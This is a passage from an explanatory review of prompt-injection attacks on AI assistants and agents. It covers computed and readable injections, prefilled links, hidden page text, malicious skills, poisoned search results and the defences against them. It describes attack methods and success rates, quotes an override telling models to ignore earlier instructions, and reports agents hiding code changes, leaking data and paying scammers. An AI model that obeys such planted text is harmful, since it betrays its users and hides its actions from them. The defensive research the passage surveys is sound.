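| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Completed action | 2–8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Five open models | Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-4B | Keyword in the reply | 97–100 |
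| Wang and colleagues | Five open models | GPT-4o | Keyword in the reply | 24 |
| Wang and colleagues | Five open models and GPT-4o's probabilities | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Keyword in the reply | 87 |

### What could explain the disagreement

Both groups tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, with results of 7.7% and 87.3%. Their tasks, surrogate models and search algorithms all differed. The form of the prompt can't explain the gap, because both groups wrapped a readable instruction in computed tokens.

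The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. Both groups also attacked versions of Qwen3-4B with full access to its weights, so transfer played no role. Wang and colleagues succeeded at least 98% of the time on each of their three kinds of task, while Hofer and colleagues succeeded about 24% of the time. Getting a model to print a sentence in a summary is much easier than getting an agent to abandon its work, choose the right tool and fill in the right details. Wang and colleagues had also improved the search algorithm, which explains some of the difference. With the older algorithm, their success rate on Qwen3-4B fell to 32% for reviews and 14% for question answering, though it stayed near 100% for news summaries.

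The success criterion was also lenient. A summary of reviews counted as a success if it contained the word "useless", which would include a summary that mentions one reviewer's complaint. Such accidental successes seem to have been rare, since a simple hand-written attack scored 0% on four of the seven open models under the same rule. But the attack only had to put a keyword in a summary, which is much less than stealing a conversation.

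The choice of surrogates matters too. The search did not use Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B, but its five surrogates included two older Llama models and an older Qwen model, so the high success on those targets is consistent with Hofer and colleagues' finding that prompts transfer within a family. The Falcon and Gemini results are harder to explain this way, although the search for the Gemini prompts also used another company's leading model. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one surrogate and that prompts trained on several might have transferred better. Neither group tested prompts trained on several surrogates against agents with tools, the experiment that would help most to settle the question.

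A low success rate on a strong model also doesn't necessarily mean that transfer failed. Hofer and colleagues' best attack, tuned directly on GPT-5, succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts. A transferred prompt could hardly have done much better, so the under 2% rate for transferred prompts mostly reflects how hard GPT-5 was to hijack with any of these methods.

The evidence suggests that an adversarial prompt trained on one open model has a good chance of working on a closely related model, but a poor chance of working on an agent that uses an unrelated one. Training on several surrogate models can produce a prompt that works on unrelated models when the attacker wants them to output a fixed sentence. It is still unknown whether this also works when the attacker wants a tool call that depends on the victim's conversation.

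### Attacking without a close surrogate

An attacker who can query the target model does not need a surrogate. The best method in Hofer and colleagues' study, a tree search called TAP, does not require access to the target's weights. One language model writes several versions of an injection, and a second scores the target's response to each from 1 to 10. The program drops the lowest-scoring versions and has the first model develop the others. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's general prompts succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the gradient method. A search for one task took about 36 minutes with TAP and an hour and a half with the gradient method. The 45.2% success rate does not show that the prompts work on other models, because TAP queried Qwen3-4B throughout the search.

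Using the weights brought little benefit. On two of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, random replacements succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided ones about 25%. The quality of the model that writes the injections mattered far more. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the writer cut the success rate of general prompts on Qwen3-4B from 45.2% to 10.7%. The writer could also refuse to cooperate, sometimes by producing a well-formed injection that warned the target not to trust it.

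A 4.7% success rate per attempt against GPT-5 is low, but an attacker can try more than once. General prompts succeeded at least once in four separate attempts on 30% of the task pairs. They never worked on the travel tasks, which the researchers had kept out of the search. GPT-5 often asked the user for more details before acting, which stopped attacks that relied on the agent acting alone.

The prompts that did work on GPT-5 differed from those that worked on Qwen. Qwen3-4B often obeyed text disguised as an urgent order from an administrator. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and went on with the user's task, but it was more vulnerable to text that fitted the task, such as a bill containing the attacker's payment details. In one case GPT-5 remarked that the account number looked odd and asked for confirmation, but it still included the number in its plan for the payment.

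*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the writing model more information about each failure. A program checks what the agent did, labels the attempt as successful, partly successful, detected or ignored, and adds a short explanation, such as that the agent completed one of two steps. The writing model then rewrites the injection based on all earlier attempts. The process starts from disguises people used in a large public hacking competition, such as presenting the injection as a configuration setting or a step in recovering from an error.

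Chen and colleagues' method, which combines disguises with repeated rewriting, had a higher success rate than AgentDojo's standard prompts on all four models they tested, across 510 AgentDojo cases. The rate rose from 32.9% to 47.8% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most vulnerable model, and from 11.6% to 17.5% on GLM-5.1, the least vulnerable. Some of the increase may come from having more tries, since the program keeps rewriting until an attempt succeeds or its budget runs out. However, both parts of the method seem to matter. When Chen and colleagues used a separate benchmark to try to make an agent on Qwen3.5-27B take harmful actions, disguises alone succeeded in 24% of cases, rewriting alone in 18%, and the two together in 67%.

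The attacks also fully succeeded on five of nine targets in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This tested the agent's software and not a Claude model, because Claude Code was running on MiniMax-M2.1. It ran in a sandbox that approved every action automatically. The attacks leaked information and made outside connections, but none fully achieved a lasting change to files or memory.

All these methods require the attacker to see how the agent reacts. An attacker can't watch a victim's agent, but can often open an account for the same product and test prompts there. This takes many queries, which the vendor may notice or limit.

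Attackers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections, rewarding it whenever the target obeys. RL-Hammer, a method from 2025, works this way. The trained model can then produce new injections without a new search for each one. Hofer and colleagues mention two relevant results on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found gradient methods weaker than reinforcement learning and the other search methods they tried. *AutoInject* (2026) used reinforcement learning to produce transferable text that succeeded at high rates on several frontier models. These results suggest that the difficulty of transferring prompts between model families applies more to gradient search than to computed prompts in general.

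Another option is to keep a surrogate but use it differently. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran thousands of known attack texts through an open model and recorded its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. They trained a small classifier to predict from these activations whether an attack would succeed. Without querying the target, a program then changes an attack text one word at a time, using replacements that a second language model rates as natural in that place. It usually keeps a change that improves the classifier's score, and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, so that it doesn't get stuck.

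Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 49.6% on five models. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it sounds, because the five include the two surrogate models used to train the prompts and two older models from the same families. Only GPT-4o-mini was closed. They also studied direct injection, in which the attacker types into the application, so the method needs further testing on planted text.

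Finally, attackers can get useful information from a vendor's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a private version of a closed model on their own examples. The service may report the training loss, the same quantity that a prompt search tries to reduce. Labunets and colleagues (2025) used a fine-tuning service to compute injections for a model whose weights they did not have. The vendor can't easily stop reporting the loss, because honest customers need it to judge whether their training is working.

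Fu and colleagues expected an attack of their kind to be extremely hard to compute without the target model's weights. Wang and colleagues' result on GPT-4o suggests that probabilities from the target can largely replace the weights, at least for a fixed sentence.

### Readable or unreadable prompts

Most of these methods produce readable text. TAP and *IterInject* produce ordinary language with a false pretext, and Li and colleagues' program favours words that fit their surroundings. A model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts will probably also stay close to ordinary language unless the reward favours something else. A search that uses reported probabilities or a fine-tuning loss can still choose the prompt token by token, so it could produce an unreadable one.

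When an AI agent runs the prompt, often nobody reads it, so obfuscation no longer looks like the attacker's best choice. A false invoice may also be harder to recognise as an attack than a line of strange symbols.

*Imprompter* doesn't show otherwise, because nobody had optimised its English prompts. A few rounds of rewriting might well have closed the gap on LeChat. The English prompt's main weakness there was that it often failed to trigger a valid call, and anyone testing it on the product would have seen this at once.

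A prompt meant for users, unlike one meant for agents, has to get past a person. A readable prompt that steals a conversation must ask the model to collect the user's details and send them away, and a careful user could notice. Rewriting can make the request sound innocent, but the researchers optimised their disguises against models and did not test them on people. An obfuscated prompt hides the request, but the user must be willing to paste something they can't read. It also gives the attacker a reason to target users of particular assistants, preferably ones whose makers have released a similar open model.

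## How do people come to run a stranger's prompt?

A user who can't tell what a prompt does has to judge it by where it came from and what its publisher promises. The attacker writes the promise and often chooses where the prompt is posted. Someone who copies a prompt from a forum at least has the text in front of them, but someone who runs one by clicking a link may never look at it.

### Marketplaces and social media

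*Imprompter* names two sites where Alice might have found her prompt: PromptBase, a marketplace for prompts, and ShareGPT. The attacker posts the prompt with a false description, for instance that it polishes cover letters. That description also attracts victims who probably have a cover letter in the conversation.

Someone selling a gibberish prompt can truthfully say that a computer optimised it. This explanation is plausible because Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatically tuned prompts with harmless purposes also had high perplexity. They also suggest social media posts that dare people to see what a prompt or picture does to ChatGPT. Strangeness may help there, because a string of mixed alphabets suits a dare better than an ordinary sentence does.

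This is still hypothetical. There seems to be no documented case of a computed, unreadable prompt on a marketplace or sharing site, and *Imprompter* reports none. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the large security scans published in 2026 covered add-ons for agents, not sites like PromptBase, and a victim who got an empty reply would have little reason to report it. But attackers may see no need for computed prompts, because they have found places to put readable ones where people don't read them.

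### Links that fill in the prompt

Most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address, so anyone can write a link that opens the assistant with text already in the input box. Some versions wait for the user to press Enter, and others have run the prompt as soon as the page loaded. The user is usually logged in, so the prompt runs in their account.

In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that companies were using these links to advertise. Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic and found at least 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, meant to change what an assistant remembers about its user. The companies had mostly placed the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, though some arrived by email.

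A typical prompt asked for a summary of the page and then told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the first place to look on some topic in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts put whole passages of advertising copy into the assistant's memory. Several promoted health or financial sites, where biased advice could do real damage. The companies were all real businesses, including one that sold security products.

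The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reports that the prompts targeted Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. It also describes a real website with buttons for six assistants. Companies don't need to write the links themselves, because a free package called CiteMET supplies ready-made buttons and a tool called AI Share URL Creator generates the addresses. Their makers promote them as a way to get a site cited more often by AI assistants.

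Microsoft did not measure how often the prompts worked. Its researchers say only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot. They show one success, on a fictional website, where the assistant saved the site as a preferred source. Microsoft counted attempts, so its study doesn't show how many people clicked or how many assistants now hold a planted memory, which can influence later conversations. The true number of prompts is probably higher, because Microsoft would not have counted a button whose link never appeared in the email traffic.

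These companies wrote their prompts in plain English, and a user could have read them in the link's address by hovering over the button. The companies didn't need to obfuscate the prompts because they could rely on most people not to check.

The same kind of link can steal data. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, that needed a single click. The prompt in the link was disguised as a puzzle about a picture of a bird, and solving it made Copilot contact a server that the researchers controlled. The server replied with another instruction, which asked for another detail, such as the user's location or a summary of their last conversation. The user could not have learned from the original prompt what the later instructions would ask for. Copilot's safeguard against leaking data this way checked only the first web request, so the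 researchers had Copilot make each request twice. The Next Web reports that Microsoft learned of the flaw in August 2025 and fixed it in January 2026.

By the time of Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), Copilot normally ran a prefilled prompt only after the user pressed Enter. The researchers asked Copilot why a link could not run a prompt by itself, and its answer mentioned an undocumented, supposedly disabled setting that would allow this. When they added the setting to a link, the prompt ran as soon as the page loaded. It could search the user's connected email, files and calendar, and it kept running after the user closed the tab. Microsoft fixed the flaw on August 18, 2026, about eight months after Varonis reported it. Varonis, which sells data-security software, saw no sign that anyone had used the attack against real victims.

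### Text the user cannot see

Waiting for the user to press Enter protects them only if the text box shows everything the model will receive. In March 2026, news sites reported an attack on Claude that got around this safeguard. Oasis Security explains that Claude's prefilled links are meant to let the user review the text before sending it. But certain HTML tags, the codes that format web pages, did not appear in the box and still reached the model. A user could approve a harmless request and send hidden instructions along with it. Anthropic has since fixed that part of the attack, according to Oasis Security's *Claudy Day*.

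Users can also copy and paste hidden text without knowing it. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible shape. When someone copies a passage containing these characters into a prompt, the model receives them as tokens along with the visible words. In the copying exploit that Greshake and colleagues cited, an attentive user could have noticed the extra lines after pasting, but invisible characters would not show on the screen.

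Unlike an obfuscated prompt, hidden text would be easy to understand if the software displayed it.

### Skills and rule files

A skill is a package of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular task. The agent has a short description of each installed skill and loads the full instructions when a task seems to match. Installing a stranger's skill therefore means running their prompt every time the agent loads it, with the user's own access to files and programs.

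Anthropic's Claude Code introduced skills in October 2025. Within three months, two public registries listed 98,380 of them, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected for *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They filtered the skills for suspicious patterns, then ran the remaining 4,287 in isolated containers containing fake passwords and keys and watched for attempts to send these out. After manual review, they confirmed 157 skills as malicious. One, an email tool, secretly copied every message to an attacker.

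Liu and colleagues found 632 flaws in the 157 skills, 84% of them in the plain-language instruction files. Only 16 of the flaws involved instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters. None of the researchers' 13 attack categories is specifically for computed prompts, but they based the categories on known attacks and might have counted a computed prompt under one of them.

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security firm Snyk (2026, *Technical Report*) found 76 malicious skills among 3,984, mostly from the marketplace ClawHub. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. The researchers think the two reinforce each other, because the injected text leads the agent to accept code that a person would reject.

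Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. They reviewed 359 that their detectors had flagged and confirmed 131 as malicious, of which 82 posed as ordinary tools. One of these offered to prepare a project for release. It gathered every password and key in the project folder and uploaded them to what it called team storage. Its description said no step needed approval.

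| Study | Skills scanned | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% |

The first figure is higher partly because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues used a historical copy of ClawHub, which included skills that had since disappeared, and counted copies republished under new names. All three figures are minimums. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran each skill for at most 60 seconds. When they rechecked a sample of unconfirmed candidates, most contained triggers that had not fired in that time.

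Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security, a security vendor, analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, including ordinary code packages, agent skills and MCP servers, which are programs that supply an agent with tools. Of the skills that Ox flagged, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a tool's description to mislead the agent. About 44% of the flagged skills contained instructions for agents to send data out, and none ran code on installation.

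These percentages cover only skills that Ox already found suspicious, so they don't mean that a quarter of all skills contain an injection. Sending data out isn't always malicious, since a legitimate skill might post a report to a team's chat. Ox sells protection against such threats, so it has an interest in making them look serious. Its 26% doesn't contradict Snyk's 91%, because Snyk's figure covers only skills researchers confirmed as malicious.

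Rule files work much like skills, but they belong to a project. A file called AGENTS.md describes the project's conventions to a programming agent, which treats the file as trusted. A developer who copies one from a stranger's project also copies the stranger's instructions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tests a related case, in which a malicious code library wrote the rule file. The file contained instructions for OpenAI's agent Codex to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this did not add significantly to the risk of using a malicious library. That seems fair for this test, since such a library can already run code, but the reply doesn't cover a rule file that a developer copies on purpose.

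### Why ranking the user first does not help

A model that ranks its user above outside content gives these prompts the user's rank, as it does with Alice's prompt. In the *CoSnitch* attack, the prompt in the link could do anything a typed request could. Training the model to apply the ranking more strictly would, if anything, make it follow such a prompt more faithfully.

With links, the mistake happens before the model is involved. The assistant's web page takes the text from the link's address, so its origin is known, but the page puts it where the user normally types, and the model receives it as a user message. A developer could track the origin and give the text less authority. Varonis recommends something close to this: vendors should treat prefilled prompts as untrusted from start to finish. This would be harder with pasted text, because people often paste in requests they wrote themselves.

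Lowering the rank of a skill would defeat its purpose, since a skill is only useful if the agent follows it. Etteib and colleagues point out that most defences against injection rely on a boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. In a skill, the malicious instruction sits among legitimate ones from the same author. They tried one such defence, Attention Tracker, which looks for signs inside the model that new instructions are drawing its attention away from the original ones. It scored 0.564 on skills, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, presumably because a skill is full of instructions that are supposed to draw attention.

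### Remedies for links and pasted text

The simplest remedy is to show the user the whole prompt before it runs. This could work well against the prompts in Microsoft's study, because their purpose is clear from the text. Microsoft advises users to look for phrases such as "remember" and "from now on", and not to paste prompts from untrusted sources. But the remedy works only if people read the prompt, and none of these studies measured whether they do. It would also have done little against *Reprompt*, where most of the instructions came later, and would not have helped Alice, who saw her whole prompt.

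Vendors should probably make users press a key before a prefilled prompt runs, everywhere such prompts are accepted. This adds only one keystroke for honest users, and it gives victims a chance to stop an attack that would otherwise need just one click. *CoSnitch* shows that vendors also have to remove old settings that bypass the rule. Apps need the same check as websites. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* examines links that open Claude's desktop app, and stresses that the earlier attack on the website still relied on the user pressing Enter.

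Stripping invisible characters is the most dependable of the three because software can do it without relying on the user's judgment. It shouldn't strip them all, because Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how letters join, and some emoji need them too. A developer could remove the kinds that have no such use and display the rest as visible marks. HTML tags need similar treatment so that the box shows exactly what the model will receive. None of this affects an *Imprompter* prompt, which is made of ordinary visible symbols.

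### Remedies for skills

Marketplaces can check skills and other add-ons for agents before listing them, but many do not. OX Security says that 9 of 11 marketplaces for MCP servers accepted a malicious entry without review, and that only GitHub's registry blocked it.

When marketplaces do scan skills, how many malicious ones they catch depends heavily on the scanner. Etteib and colleagues tested two scanners already in use on a sample with 65 malicious skills. SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 10, while their own method caught 62. Their method uses a small model to pick out the passages that most strongly attract a model's attention, and a larger model to judge only those passages. The comparison favours their method, because the sample came from skills that their own detectors had flagged. In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the same setup caught only about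 half. Still, scanning all 134,934 skills cost an estimated $34 in fees for the larger model, which a marketplace could easily afford.

Reports from outsiders also help if registries act on them. The registries removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, but 8 of the 76 that Snyk identified were still available when Snyk published. Users can't rely on download counts to judge whether a skill is safe, because attackers can inflate them, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw malicious skills with many downloads.

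Review can also miss changes made after a skill is approved, as the security firm AIR demonstrated in June 2026. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the experiment. AIR wrote a skill for designing web pages with a real Google tool. The skill told the agent to consult the tool's documentation, treat it as authoritative, install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe notes that an honest author might write every one of these lines. But the documentation link led to a lookalike site that AIR owned, and AIR changed the site's content after the skill passed the marketplaces' checks. A scanner reading the skill file would have found no malicious line before or after the change.

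Requiring publishers to prove who they are would make some attacks harder. A single actor produced 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, largely by impersonating known brands, and identity checks would expose that impersonation. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. However, some publishers may be willing to release something malicious under their real names.

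A digital signature lets software check that a file comes from a particular publisher and that nobody has altered it since. This helps when an attacker replaces a good file with a bad one. *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a vendor's analysis that skills are less exposed to such swaps than MCP servers, because a skill is usually a fixed file that the user updates by hand, while some servers fetch the newest version every time. But Ox reports that 82% of the malicious components it tracked, apparently MCP servers, were malicious in the first version it saw, so a signature on one of those would only confirm that the malicious file was intact.

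AIR's skill would also have passed a signature check, because the file itself never changed. To prevent this, the signature would have to cover everything the skill loads, which is only possible if the skill is self-contained, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. Their example is a skill for Moltbook, a site for AI agents, that regularly checks for and downloads new versions of its own instructions. Whoever runs the site could redirect the agents of 1.5 million users at once. Only 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub depended on outside code or instructions in this way, so a marketplace could ban the practice without losing many skills. Banning links to documentation like the one AIR used would be harder, because nearly 18% of ClawHub's skills fetch content from third parties, many of them for good reasons.

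## How do agents come to read a planted prompt?

A planted prompt can reach an agent without anyone choosing to run it. When a user asks a question, the agent searches the web and opens some of the results, and software converts those pages into text or pictures for the model. The attacker has to get the prompt onto one of those pages but can't see most of the later steps, where the prompt may be lost.

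### From publication to search results

An attacker who doesn't own a website can often plant a prompt in the comments on someone else's. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether such comments would get past the software that collects training data. It inserted comments into saved copies of web pages, and about 72% of them remained after a common tool extracted the pages' main text. An agent's software may use a different tool, but it also has to separate an article from the rest of the page. Site owners can block these prompts by moderating comments, but this doesn't help when the attacker owns the site.

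Next, the agent has to find the page. Many systems search by meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the system returns the documents whose lists are closest to the question's. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of search on 11 standard document collections with 100 questions each. For every question, they planted one text containing an instruction for the model and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. It never did, presumably because an instruction for a model has little in common with a question about a topic such as tax.

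They got around this by putting a short computed string in front of the instruction. Write $q$ for the question, $a$ for the attacker's instruction, $x$ for the added string and $E$ for the embedding model. The planted text makes the top five if

$$\text{sim}\big(E(q), E(x + a)\big) > s_5(q)$$

where sim measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and $s_5(q)$ is the similarity of the fifth-best genuine document. The attacker doesn't need the embedding model's weights. A program draws many random strings, asks the model's public service to embed them, and makes the tokens of the best ones more likely in the next round. About ten tokens were enough for nearly perfect retrieval on most of the collections, at a cost of as little as $0.21 per question.

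Each string targets one question, which the attacker has to guess in advance, and works best on the embedding model the attacker used to compute it. Strings computed on a small Qwen model got the text into the results only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Many good documents on the subject also make the attack harder, because they raise $s_5(q)$.

Public search engines also use information such as links and a site's reputation, which these collections don't contain. Much cruder tricks can work against keyword search. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built pages around 300 questions about scientific claims. Pages that repeated the question's main terms in the title and opening sentence always reached the top ten results. Pages that copied most of a relevant abstract and added an instruction at the end did so 76% of the time.

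Zhou and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, then added a filter between the search ranking and the model. It scores each page on relevance, signs of search manipulation and resemblance to an instruction. If the score is too high, it withholds the page and moves the next result up. With keyword search, the share of planted pages that reached the model fell from 94% to 16%, and the ranking of genuine documents barely changed. That is a good result for a simple filter, but they trained it on the same four kinds of planted page they tested it on, and nobody tried to write a page that would get past it. It is also unclear how many hijackings the filter would prevent, because the two small models they tried didn't clearly follow any of the planted instructions even without it.

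None of this helps when the agent reads something it didn't search for, such as a page whose address the user gave it or an email that arrives. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, who work for Brave, the maker of a competing browser, reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that asking the AI browser Fellou to go to a website was enough to make it send the page's visible text to its model. Brave advises keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and starting it only when the user explicitly asks.

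### What the model receives from a page

What the model receives may differ considerably from what a person would see on the same page. Here is a harmless page for a swimming pool, with a white background and four fruits in places where a visitor wouldn't notice them:

```html
<p>The pool opens at 7 am.</p>
<!-- Comment: apples -->
<div style="position:absolute; left:-9999px">Off-screen block: pears</div>
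<p style="color:white">White text: plums</p>
<img src="pool.jpg" alt="Image description: cherries">
```

In a browser, the visitor sees the opening time and a photograph. The table shows what three common conversions would pass to a model.

| Part of the page | Extracted text | HTML | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comment (apples) | No | Yes | No |
| Off-screen block (pears) | Yes | Yes | No |
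| White text (plums) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Image description (cherries) | No | Yes | No |

The HTML column is all "yes" because HTML is the page's source code. A screenshot contains only what the browser draws, so none of the fruits appear in it unless the photograph fails to load and the browser displays its description instead.

Text extraction is the least intuitive of the three. A simple extractor collects the words inside each element and ignores colour and position. MDN's *Node*, a reference page for web programmers, describes a browser function that works this way and another, innerText, that leaves out hidden elements. But innerText would still include the pears and the plums, because the browser lays out both pieces of text and so doesn't treat them as hidden, even if nobody can see them.

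Many browser agents use a fourth format, the accessibility tree, which browsers build for screen readers. Its appeal, according to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), is that it can reduce a form field from over 100 lines of HTML to a few lines giving its role and label. On the pool page, it would drop the apples but normally keep the pears, plums and cherries, since image descriptions are meant for people who can't see the image. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) computed prompts with the gradient search of Zou and colleagues and placed them in a page's HTML. An agent running on Llama 3.1 read them through the accessibility tree and gave away login details or clicked on advertisements.

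*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test whose results match the "extracted text" column. In September 2026, Adrian Saxton put up a fake council page about bin collections and asked his own agents what the service cost. The page contained six instructions for AI readers, such as to email his configuration files to an outside address or to tell him the £52 subscription was free. Text extraction removed two of them, which were in an HTML comment and an image description. The other four were in white text, a block that browsers don't display, a one-pixel element and a visible note, and they all reached the model as ordinary text.

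Documents can also give a model different text from what a person sees. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) examined ten open-source tools that extract text from Office files. One of them, markitdown, extracted nine kinds of invisible text from PowerPoint files, including speaker notes, hidden slides and image descriptions. Two others dropped headers and footnotes that a reader would see. PDFs can mislead a model without any hidden text. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) describes files that change the order in which software reads the visible words, or that make the software decode the characters wrongly. Most AI platforms it tested either let a given trick through nearly every time or blocked it nearly every time, so an attacker can usually find out whether a trick works on a platform by testing it once or twice.

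Developers can therefore stop many planted prompts by changing how they convert pages. Removing known hiding methods one by one probably won't work, because there are so many, and *PhantomLint* (2025) argues that detection shouldn't depend on how the author hid the text. Developers can meet that requirement by comparing the extracted text with what a person would see on the screen. However, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that models followed planted prompts more often in plain text than in HTML, which preserves clues about where each piece of text came from, so the conversion that lets the most hidden text through isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

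### From the context to an action

After conversion, the page's text is in the model's context next to the user's request. Saxton asked about the bins from his phone, through a setup like that of his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. In all three cases, the model gave the correct price, listed the four instructions that survived conversion as untrusted text and did nothing else. The test covered only one page and one person's system, and Saxton doesn't rely on the model to recognise planted instructions on other pages. After one of his agents reads a web page, separate software blocks it from writing files, sending messages or running commands for the rest of that run.

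Vendors also restrict what an agent can do after reading a page. Willison (2026) writes that Claude's page-fetching tool may open only the exact addresses that the user typed or a search returned. This rule makes it hard to leak data by putting it in a new address, though the researcher Ayush Paul found a loophole. Restrictions on single actions can also miss a harmful sequence. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes how the programming agent, asked only to summarise a web page, took a series of small steps that each looked defensible, though nobody had approved the series as a whole.

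### Two campaigns from 2026

The security company Zscaler found attackers using most of this path on the live web. Its report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two campaigns (summarised in Mascellino, 2026). Zscaler sells protection against such threats, and the report ends with the name its own product uses when it detects them.

One campaign targeted programming agents with a website that imitated the documentation of a Python library. The attacker filled the page's code with words developers search for when an installation fails, so that the page would rank highly in search results. In text placed off-screen, the attacker attributed an error to a missing licence key and gave instructions to buy one for $3. The attacker repeated the offer, with a link to a card payment page, in the page's structured data, a machine-readable summary meant for search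 engines. The agent could also pay about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet, after which the page generated a fake key. Zscaler traced ten similar sites through the attacker's account on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

A Zscaler research director told SC Media that he suspected the attacker kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. That sounds plausible, and it means a spending limit alone would be a poor defence. Asking the user to approve each payment would work better, although the visible page was also designed to trick human developers into making the same payment.

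Zscaler tested 26 models in a sandbox, using an agent that could browse the web and make payments. The agent had no spending limit and was told to act independently. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scam can therefore work on some models, but the hidden text may not be the reason. The agents could also have read the visible request for payment, and Zscaler doesn't report a test with the hidden text removed. There is also no evidence that the attacker made any money from agents, since the payments the wallet had received were larger than the page requested.

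The other campaign used a fake copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar address. The attacker packed the title and other metadata with phrases like "DeBank Login" and listed the real company's domain as the publisher in the structured data. Hidden text near the bottom of the page told models to ignore their earlier instructions, treat the site as the authoritative source and rank it first for several searches. It also told them not to mention "auction", the word at the end of the fake address.

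For this site, Zscaler removed the payment tool, gave the 26 models the text of web pages, and asked which addresses they could trust. Because Zscaler supplied the pages, the test did not include the search step. No model accepted the false site when the genuine one was also supplied. GPT-5.4 accepted the false site when given other sources but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given no other source. A practical remedy would therefore be for an agent to look up an organisation's official address before trusting a page about money.

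### Pictures and pop-ups

Agents that work from screenshots avoid most hidden text, but an attacker can put the prompt in the image itself, sometimes just by using faint text. Chaikin and Sahib wrote instructions in pale blue on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice. When a user of Perplexity's Comet browser took a screenshot of the page and asked about it, Comet read and followed the instructions.

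The attacker can also use the image methods described earlier to compute an image that contains no writing. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, did this for agents that operate a Windows computer. They placed a computed patch, covering about a seventh of the screen, in a desktop wallpaper or the picture of a social media post. The patch was meant to make the model write a short program, which the agent's software would then execute. One program filled the computer's memory and another opened a website. A test counted as a success only if the model wrote the program exactly.

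A patch computed for one task and one screen always worked there, but never on a different screen. Patches computed on many tasks and screens also worked on ones that the search had not used. There, they succeeded every time when the model always picked its most likely token, and 75 to 90% of the time when it picked tokens more randomly. They were less reliable with different software for labelling the items on the screen (40 to 98% in the easier setting) and when the agent had already taken several steps to reach the website (42 and 67% for the two programs on new screens).

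The main obstacle was getting an image patch to work on models it wasn't computed on. Aichberger and colleagues computed one patch on three Llama models, and it worked on all three but failed on a fourth from the same family. They also assumed that no icon covered the wallpaper patch and that the poisoned post was at the top of the feed. An attacker can't arrange either condition, but can easily post many copies. Aichberger and colleagues point out that with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers.

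An attacker can plant a prompt in a pop-up without computing it or hiding it. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) describes an attacker who buys advertising space, tampers with a vulnerable website or emails a clickable picture. Experienced people ignore such pop-ups, but agents running on five leading models of 2024 clicked on them 86% of the time on average. The pop-ups nearly halved the number of tasks the agents completed, even though clicking did nothing in the experiment. On a real site, a click could have downloaded malware.

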